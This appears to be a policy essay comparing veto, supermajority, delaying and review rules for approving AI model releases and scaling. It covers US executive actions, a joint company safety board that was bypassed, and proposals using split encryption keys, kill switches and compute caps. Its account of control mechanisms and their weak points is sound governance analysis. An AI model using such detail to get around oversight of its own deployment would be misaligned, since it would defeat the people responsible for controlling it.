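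The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has a longer record of failure. Its 65 members include all the countries with nuclear weapons, and it takes even procedural decisions by consensus. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. In August 1996 India blocked agreement on a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The Conference has not produced a treaty in the 30 years since.

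In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations on a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Pakistan then prevented the talks from starting, arguing that a ban on future production would make India's larger stocks a permanent advantage. Because this was a conflict over security rather than a misreading of evidence, sharing more data would not have resolved it.

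Moving a text to a body that votes by majority avoids the veto over adoption, but it cannot make the objectors comply. The test-ban treaty takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including that of India, which had refused the text in Geneva.

It is hard to blame consensus alone, because the Conference succeeded under the same rule in 1992, when relations between the great powers were unusually good. Consensus makes a body's output depend on its least willing member, so the body performs badly when relations among its members are worst, which may also be when they most need new safety rules.

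### A veto protects the default

These cases look inconsistent on whether vetoes are good for safety, but they look much more alike when compared by what happens when nobody can agree.

| Proposal | What one refusal preserves | Cautious outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the Antarctic mining ban | The ban | Yes |
| Raise the krill catch limit | The present limit | Yes |
| Create a marine reserve | Fishing under present rules | No |
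| Renew an expiring conservation measure | Nothing, since the measure lapses | No |
| Add a technology to the Wassenaar lists | Trade without a common control | No |
| Ban production of material for nuclear weapons | Freedom to produce it | No |

A veto keeps the default in place, whether or not the default is safe. If the five developers in the main example all had to agree before restricting a harmful model, the model would stay unrestricted in 57.8% of cases, the same as under the any-one rule. A body that requires unanimity for new safety measures would therefore recreate the problem that a veto over release is meant to solve.

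The Antarctic minerals convention would, sensibly, have required consensus to open an area but a lower threshold to protect one. An AI body could likewise require all its members to approve a release but let three quarters of them adopt a new test or tighten an existing limit. Nobody knows how well the Antarctic rule would have worked, because the convention never came into force.

Sorting proposals into relaxations and protections would itself cause disputes. The krill package is both, since it combines a larger catch with a reserve. An AI developer could similarly offer a new monitoring system together with an earlier release date. Requiring unanimity whenever any part of a package loosens a restriction would be the cautious rule, but it would block some packages that make everyone safer overall.

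A consensus rule would restrain model release only if developers first agreed to a ban. At present a developer can generally publish a model unless some law or contract prevents it. If developers formed a group and agreed only to decide future matters by consensus, any member could veto a new restriction, and that freedom would remain. They would first have to agree that no covered model may be released without approval. The Antarctic countries took the equivalent step in 1991, when they adopted their mining ban and made it hard to lift. That first agreement needs the consent of the actors who benefit from the present default. The Antarctic countries had an advantage here, because none of them was yet earning money from mining there.

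### What history says about acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 article on the curse that it is not at all clear from history that following their principle of conformity would have made the world better. Much of what people now call progress began with someone most contemporaries opposed.

Bostrom and colleagues' main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so they would have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have approved. But outsiders could hardly have voted on documents they were not allowed to read, and the public would face the same difficulty in voting on the secret results of a dangerous AI test.

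This concession is a stronger argument against a veto than against the majority votes that Bostrom and colleagues suggest. A unanimity rule would have stopped every act that a majority would have stopped, along with many that a majority favoured. Under that rule, Ellsberg would have needed the consent of every official with a copy.

Other unilateral acts turned out badly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported one or two dozen European rabbits for hunting, which many others could also have done. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. This is a clear example of the curse because one person's favourable estimate was enough to impose the outcome on a continent, and nobody could reverse it.

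The article's two cases about nuclear weapons are harder to judge. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. In 1979, staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, then known to perhaps four governments, and published it to weaken nuclear secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either act was a mistake.

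A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the concession much further. It notes that the 2013 version of the paper also discussed Galileo, who on a strict reading should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The essay adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that in most fields acting alone does far more good than harm. It also argues that group loyalty and the threat of lost funding, lawsuits and prison already press people to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would add to this pressure. It holds that anyone who wants to stop an action should explain the specific harm.

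The last point is sound and fits the earlier finding that a group learns much more from a refusal based on a demonstrated danger than from general unease. The examples are weaker evidence, because the curse concerns honest misjudgment and a brave act against an unjust authority does not test it. Tubman saved people from slavery and Schindler saved people from the Nazis, so their opponents did not share their aims. A commenter makes a similar objection about the Pentagon Papers, since many of those who kept silent had taken part in what the papers revealed.

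Petrov's case, by contrast, is much closer to a veto. In 1983 this Soviet officer received a computer warning of American missiles, judged it false and reported it as a malfunction. One person declined to pass on an alarm that might have led to a dangerous step, rather than forcing such a step on everyone else.

The principle of conformity applies to blocking an initiative as well as to starting one. Most of the governments involved still supported the minerals convention when Australia refused it, so under a strict reading of the principle, Hawke should have gone along with them. Anyone who admires the result of Australia's refusal therefore has a reason to favor vetoes and a reason to distrust conformity.

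The essay also claims that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. Rotblat and *The Progressive*, both discussed in the paper it criticises, are counterexamples. Both dealt with the most destructive weapons then known or imagined, and both acted for what they believed was the public good.

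### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the good record of unilateral acts may be an illusion, because people remember the successes, which may have been rarer than the failures but more dramatic. This doesn't show that the acts did more harm than good. Suppose that out of 100 acts, five each did 50 units of good and 95 each did 3 units of harm. The total is a loss of 35, although someone who remembers only the successes would count a gain of 250. If each failure did 2 units of harm instead, the total would be a gain of 60. Nobody has the measurements needed to distinguish these two cases.

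The cases also leave out everyone who considered acting and didn't. If ten people had each kept a discovery to themselves, whether dangerous or useful, historians would probably know of none of them. A fair test would start from a list of occasions when several people could have acted, such as every proposal to bring a new species to Australia, and record what happened in each. Famous cases are a poor substitute for such a list. They can also make deadlock look more common than it is, because committees that agree without trouble rarely make the news.

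Such examples can show that a mechanism operates outside a model. Antarctica shows that the same rule can protect a ban in one forum and prevent a reserve in another, and the rabbit case shows that one person's error can do lasting damage to millions of others. The examples cannot supply the error rates or the value of R that a group would need to choose between a majority and a veto.

Another reply is that unilateral acts may have helped in the past only because society suppressed dissent too strongly. The unilateralist's curse would then partly offset that suppression. In the main example, the best threshold for each of five people is about 1.13. If fear of punishment made each of them act only when their estimate was above 2, the group would take a harmful step worth −1 only 0.7% of the time but would miss a good one worth +1 in 42% of cases. Asking these people to be still more cautious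 would be a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest science has changed since then, because it now gives prizes and prestige to whoever is first with an original idea. The essay argues that pressures to conform are still strong. Both claims can be true of different actors. An employee who wants to publish a company's secret test results risks their career, while a company that publishes a model may gain users and publicity. Most of the reasons to fear too much conformity apply to the employee, but a veto over model releases would bind the company.

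Conformity can also damage the group's judgment. A commenter on the essay argues that agreement among people who usually think differently is especially strong evidence, and that pressure to agree destroys that evidence. This matches the earlier result that shared errors remove much of the benefit of voting. The commenter proposes to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which a group with a veto could do by having its members record their judgments before they see anyone else's.

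In the most important reply, several commenters accept that acting alone has usually been good but think newer inventions are different because they can do lasting harm to the whole world. One compares them with the machine gun, which somebody else would have invented slightly later, so its inventor mostly affected the timing, whereas an invention that could end civilisation affects more than that. Others reply that every age could have said this about its own inventions, and cite gunpowder and the printing press.

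The sceptics are right that people have often feared new inventions too much. But a good record so far is weak evidence about a technology that could cause a global catastrophe, since a civilisation that had suffered one might have nobody left to record it. Commenters also point out that most decisions, even now, carry no such risk. Like Armstrong's argument, this supports a veto only over the few models that could do extreme harm. A published model can reach every continent within a day, whereas Austin's rabbits took decades to spread across one, and farmers could at least fence and poison them.

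## Blocking rules in use and proposed for AI

No group of developers or countries has to agree before one of them releases an AI model. A developer can withhold its own model, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it can also stop an American company's release. Most plans for sharing the decision more widely leave one or two members with far more power than the rest.

### Who can stop a release now

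The developer is the first check on a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model, as *The Oracle's Gambit* describes. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it, so the most optimistic developer can still decide for everyone.

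President Trump added a voluntary government check on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

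Formally, the government can examine a model but can't refuse its release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved in drafting the order wanted mandatory testing, but that David Sacks secured a voluntary system and a short window. The law firm Fenwick says in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. It also says the public may wait longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners usually get the model first.

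The order's test covers only hacking. A model that was unusually good at biology and mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although the case for unequal stakes is strongest in biology. The order also treats hosted access and open weights alike.

### The order against Anthropic

Ten days later the government used a different power. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans.

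Bove reported that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. The government never published the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on Anthropic's description of it as an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities.

Outsiders can't tell whether this block was wrongful, because they haven't seen the government's evidence. Anthropic thought the order might rest on a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The security expert Alex Stamos argued for lifting the ban in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He accepted that Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws and very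 good at writing working attacks, but thought people exaggerated its lead. Anthropic had never released Mythos to the public, so ordinary users lost only Fable.

The order worked because the models were hosted, so Anthropic could switch them off within a day and back on in under three weeks. If the company had published the weights, the letter would have come too late to withdraw them.

Anthropic said that government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law. The statistics give some support to this position. If a release needs approval from both the developer and the government, the two would wrongly release 2.5% of harmful models and wrongly block 29.2% of good ones, at the error rates of the main example. A slight inequality of stakes is enough to justify requiring unanimity from two equally skilled reviewers, so a single government check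 is much easier to defend than a veto for each of five developers. This result depends, however, on the government judging independently and wanting only the common good.

### A voluntary framework that the public can't read

Critics doubt that second assumption. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The request therefore delayed the broad launch by at least 12 days.

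In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the government had also begun deciding which organisations could use new models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

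The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best models for two weeks will find it hard to refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view by late June. Their argument rests on how companies probably interpret the government's actions, since nobody has produced evidence of a direct threat to OpenAI. But if a company expects punishment for going ahead, the government has something close to a veto, regardless of the order's terms.

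Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

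Secrecy bears on the holdout problem because a government that never has to explain a refusal can refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other, or holding up one company's release while letting a favoured rival go ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under a secret framework.

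### A board that two companies shared

Microsoft and OpenAI tried joint sign-off on a small scale through their Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (The New York Times, June 2024), Kevin Roose reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained the unreleased GPT-4.

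Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the test.

One incident is little evidence of how often such boards fail, but it does show a weakness in any veto over something a member already holds. Microsoft had a working copy of the model, so the approval requirement was only a promise between partners, and nothing physically stopped Microsoft from breaking it. A group of rivals would have less reason to keep such a promise than these two companies, which had a contract and a shared commercial interest.

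### Two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders

The most detailed voting rule for AI releases is in the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for an international project, published by Forethought in January 2026. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation set up to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The double two-thirds rule described earlier would apply to both deploying a model and publishing its weights. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block either step.

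The United States could also block alone with its 52% of the votes. The other eight founders would share only 15%, so they would be protected mainly by the test that counts founders instead of votes.

The table compares three rules for nine founders under the assumptions of the main example. It omits the vote-share test, which would depend on countries outside the founding group.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful release | Wrongful block |
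|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine | 0.087% | 4.1% |
| Six of nine, including the United States | 0.059% | 18.1% |
| All nine | Under 0.00001% | 78.9% |

The American veto prevents about 0.03 wrongful releases per hundred harmful models and causes 14 more wrongful blocks per hundred good ones. As a way to combine honest estimates, the veto is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is about 500 times worse than a wrongful block. MacAskill instead defends the American majority on the grounds that the United States already dominates AI and would probably not join a project in which it had less influence.

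The proposal ends with a plain-English draft treaty that omits the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. Under this draft, the United States could still block a decision alone, but its eight partners together could not, unless countries with about another 18% of the votes joined them.

The draft treaty may also let the United States force a release. Voting power depends on equity, and 23% of the equity is for sale to new members, including companies, whose equity carries no vote. If the project leaves non-voting equity out of the count, each share a company buys raises the weight of everyone else's votes, including those of the United States.

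| Who buys the 23% on offer | US share of votes | US share if the reserved 10% has no vote either |
|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies buy 12 points, countries 11 | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The reserved 10% is equity set aside for countries in good standing, and the draft doesn't make clear whether they would vote with it. If they would, the United States would reach two thirds only after companies bought 22 of the 23 points; if not, 12 points would be enough. With two thirds, the United States could publish the weights of the project's best model even if every other member objected, as under the any-one rule, except that no other member could do the same.

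This looks like an oversight, because the main text presents the founders' test as a real limit on American power. Restoring the test to the treaty would fix this, because the United States would again need five other founders. A blocking rule can depend heavily on details that don't look like safety measures, such as shareholders' voting rights.

The rule for scaling is looser. Members would need the project's permission to train a model outside it using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. The draft doesn't list such permissions among the major decisions, so a simple majority would be enough, and the United States would have one by itself. But the overall policy on how to scale safely would need two thirds of the votes.

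MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it is more likely that AI-driven progress in software will be modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

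### Split keys and kill switches

The proposal also tries to enforce its rules with hardware and cryptography instead of relying on trust, as Microsoft and OpenAI's board did. The project would encrypt a model's weights and give each founder a share of the key, so that unlocking the weights would require two thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill suggests a standard method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, which would let any six of nine founders combine their shares to recover the key.

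1. The secret key becomes the constant term of a polynomial of degree five, whose other coefficients are random.
2. Each founder receives the value of the polynomial at a different point.
3. Any six of these points determine the polynomial, and therefore the key.
4. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders who pool their parts learn nothing.

This is a k-of-n rule, with k = 6 and n = 9, enforced mathematically. The keys don't match the votes exactly, though. If each founder has one part, six founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even though it could have blocked the same step in a vote. Giving the United States extra parts, or requiring its part, would fix this.

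The founders' keys protect the weights in storage. To use a model, somebody has to decrypt it on a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy it. The keys would no longer protect the weights once they were leaked or published.

The kill switches follow a different rule. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the centres down. MacAskill intends this to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built a very powerful system. If one leader can use a switch alone, every founding country has a veto over running the models at all.

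| | Split keys | Kill switches |
|---|---|---|
| What they control | Access to encrypted weights | Use of the project's computers |
| Founders needed to go ahead | Six | All nine, by leaving the switches alone |
| Founders needed to stop | Four | One |
| Main danger | Copies made after unlocking | Shutdown by mistake or as a threat |

If nine leaders each judged independently whether a good system was safe to run, at least one would wrongly pull the switch 78.9% of the time. In practice, leaders would hesitate far more than this calculation assumes, because the others would see who had pulled it and might retaliate. But a founder in a trade dispute could also threaten the others by hinting at using the switch, and they would have to decide whether to believe the hint.

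MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, gives each founder its own share of the project's chips and the ability to destroy only those. If the eight smaller founders split half of the chips equally, each could destroy about 6% of the total. One of them could protest by imposing that loss on everyone, but could not end the project. Only a coalition could do serious damage, so this version is closer to a supermajority rule than a veto. Destroying chips is also harder to reverse than switching them off, so it is poorly suited to a temporary hold.

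### Compute limits that two countries control

The most complete plan for limiting scaling is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
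| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report to the treaty's technical body, plus written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |

Further training of an existing model would be capped lower, at 10^23 operations. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss took about 5 × 10^24, five times the overall maximum of 10^24. At the other end, 16 specialised AI chips of a kind common in 2025, together worth about $500,000, would take about a week to reach 10^22.

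In the middle band, the plan gives the United States and China an asymmetric veto. Inspectors from both countries must be at the training site, and either country's inspectors can withhold approval or require changes. The rule applies in every member country, so a French laboratory would need American and Chinese permission, and the French government could not grant it instead.

The same two countries would both have to agree to raise the limits. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the treaty would have a review conference every three years and that a country could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year, the others could try to ensure that the departing country didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

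Two features of the draft work against caution. First, the head of the technical body can lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the lower limits lapse after 30 days unless both countries approve them. One refusal therefore restores the looser rule, as happened when the Antarctic krill measure expired. Second, the technical body can order a pause when a training run shows worrying abilities, but either country can veto the body's decisions, so the text appears to let a government cancel a pause on its own laboratory's run. A simple repair would be to require both countries' consent to end a pause or raise a limit, but only one country's support to begin a pause or keep an emergency limit.

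The second is that a fixed number of operations doesn't represent a fixed amount of danger. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer would need only 10^22 operations for an ability that took 10^24 at the start. The limits would have to keep falling to hold the permitted level of ability constant, and both countries would have to agree to each reduction. MIRI therefore proposes restricting research into better training methods as well, which it admits is controversial and normally a bad idea.

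With only two vetoes, the plan avoids much of the deadlock common in large consensus bodies. Its designers want to keep the council small for this reason, although they expect that other powerful countries may join. Each added veto would increase the share of good proposals wrongly refused. In the main example, going from two vetoes to five roughly doubles that share.

The plan would also be easier to enforce than a promise among developers. Members would move every cluster of more than 16 such chips into monitored sites and could respond to a violation with sanctions or, as a last resort, an attack on the facility. The draft concedes that the political will for any of this doesn't exist.

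### Caution without giving one member the last word

Several mechanisms keep some of a veto's protection while reducing its drawbacks. The table shows scores for each in a group of five, assuming that members mostly judge honestly but sometimes have other aims. The scores are judgments, explained below.

| Device | Wrongful release | Wrongful block | Holdouts | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
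| Asymmetric veto | Very rare | Very common | Severe | Poor without shared control of weights or chips |
| Supermajority | Rare | Fairly common | Moderate | Fair, since split keys can enforce it |
| Delaying veto | Depends on what the group learns during the hold | Common but short | Mild | Good, since anyone can check a date |
| Refusals with reasons and review | Rare if reviewers are competent | Much less common than under a veto | Mild | Needs a reviewer with access to secrets |
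| Thresholds that rise with irreversibility | Rare for open weights | Common only for open weights | Mostly confined to open weights | Good for weights, poor for internal use |
| Early access for defenders | Does not prevent it, but reduces the harm | Short | Mild | Poor, since partners may leak |

A supermajority rule stops a single member from blocking a decision, but a small bloc still can. If four of five votes are required, two members who agree to refuse together can demand payment, as one member could under a unanimity rule. The supermajority rule is also much less useful when one member keeps a separate veto, as the United States would under MacAskill's plan. Four of the other eight members would have to refuse together to block a decision that the United States could block alone.

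#### Delaying vetoes

A delaying veto lets one member hold up a release for a fixed time. In the two-period example, a good model produced 1 unit of benefit in its first year and 10 in all, so a 90-day hold would lose about a quarter of a unit. If any one of five members could impose the hold, they would delay 57.8% of good models, but the average loss per good model would be 0.14 units, compared with 5.8 under a final veto.

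The group's gain from the hold depends on the decision it makes when the hold ends. Suppose it then votes by majority, and tests during the hold expose half of the harmful models the majority would otherwise have passed. Wrongful releases would fall from 3.1% to about 1.6%. If the tests find nothing new, the hold only delays the harm.

The rules for a hold determine whether it remains temporary. Five members who each imposed a 90-day hold in turn could delay a model for 450 days, so the holds should run at the same time. The group also needs to decide beforehand whether a model is released when the hold ends or withheld until a vote approves it. Executive Order 14409 formally uses the first arrangement. After 30 days, the developer can proceed whatever the government found, and only pressure or a separate legal power can stop it.

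A delaying veto gives a member less to sell than a permanent one. A developer might pay to avoid losing three months, especially in a race with a rival, but it would pay far more to avoid losing the release.

#### Refusals with reasons and review

Another approach lets one member block a release, subject to appeal. Suppose reviewers examine every case in which exactly one of five members refuses, and they overturn three quarters of the mistaken refusals and a quarter of the correct ones.

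| Rule for five members | Wrongful release | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| Unanimity, with review of lone refusals | 0.08% | 28.0% |
| Four of five | 0.28% | 18.1% |

Review removes about half of the wrongful blocks and allows fewer wrongful releases than a four-of-five rule. A supermajority rule overrides every lone refusal, whatever the reason for it, whereas reviewers can distinguish a demonstrated attack from a vague worry. The figures depend on reviewers being right 75% of the time in cases that divided the group, which may be optimistic. If reviewers decided by coin toss, the group would do better in some cases and worse in others than under either voting rule, and the review would add no information.

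The American experience shows why the reasons for a block matter. Anthropic's customers lost access under a June order that they could not read, and the company suspected a misunderstanding. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These conditions on a veto would have suited the June order.

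If a member refuses because a model can design a working attack, publishing the full reason would itself be dangerous. A court or panel with security clearance could see the evidence while the public got a summary. Numerical risk estimates would also help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a risk-monitoring team, separate from the staff who manage the risks, that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. A reviewer could compare a member's refusal with such an estimate, and over the years could see which members raised false alarms.

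#### Thresholds that rise with irreversibility

Earlier figures suggested requiring four approvals out of five for hosted access and all five for open weights, because only hosted access can be withdrawn. None of the current arrangements varies the threshold in this way. MacAskill's plan classes both deployment and publication as major decisions that need two-thirds approval. The American order sorts models by their hacking ability, regardless of how the developer will release them. The June block applied to models that the developer could have withdrawn at any time.

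Under a graded rule, most wrongful blocks would fall on the kinds of release that can't be undone. A member could still block open weights to extract a concession, but the developer would have less reason to give in because it could fall back on hosted access. The rule is easy to enforce for open weights, since anyone can see a public download, and hardest to enforce for internal use, which may go on for months before outsiders know the model exists.

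#### Early access for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* simulates a race between a defender and an attacker over each software flaw. The defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from the repair. In each week-long round, the chance that each step succeeds depends on which AI model the player has.

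The estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, show why a head start helps. The average times for a single flaw are below.

| Who has which model | Defender ships a repair | Attacker has a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Mythos | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

When both sides have equal models, the attacker usually finishes first unless the defender has a head start. Withholding the model from both sides gives the defender no head start, so in this contest a complete block does worse than early access for defenders.

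In the simulations, early access was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of successive models. The best head start for Mythos was about 12 weeks with one flaw to repair and 24 weeks with two. With two flaws, the frequency of attacks was 0.27 under early access and 0.34 under immediate public release.

The direction of this result is more believable than the number of weeks. The success rates came from a panel of five simulated experts, all versions of one language model, and the researchers chose the cost of delay themselves. They say their analysis doesn't give a precise duration. They also assume that no partner leaks the AI model and no rival publishes a similar one during the window. The result applies to software, where defenders can make repairs within weeks. Early access would help much less against a biological threat, for which defenders need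 years.

The American order allows the government a month but sets no minimum period for the companies and volunteers who repair widely used software. If the simulation is even roughly right, the partners' phase is the one that needs a guaranteed length. The choice of partners also matters. Much of the world's software depends on code that open-source developers maintain, so it is a bad sign that they were largely left out of the framework's preview.

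#### A waiting period before the next model

A delay can also be automatic, so that no member has to ask for it. For example, a law could make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It could also place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block training that looked too risky.

Such a wait would be about as long as the 12-week head start that early access gives defenders over attackers. Its purpose, though, would be to let evaluators examine a model while it is still inside the company and before it influences its successor, a stage that a veto over publication doesn't cover.

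An automatic wait has no holdouts, because nobody can grant or refuse it. The delay is also limited. A company that trained two much stronger models in a year would spend 120 to 180 days waiting, although its staff could continue to work with older models. The wait applies to safe and dangerous models alike, so it delays every good one, whereas a delaying veto would delay 57.8% of them. But no member has to take the blame for requesting a delay.

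The wait prevents a dangerous next step only if somebody can act on what the evaluators find. In this example the government can, because it has a separate power to block training. The law would therefore combine a short automatic delay with a veto for one member. The objections to the secret framework would apply to that veto too, unless the law required reasons and a review. Enforcement would depend on the evaluators inside the laboratories, who would have to tell whether engineers were using a new model for research or only testing it. That may be hard in a company where AI already writes most of the code.
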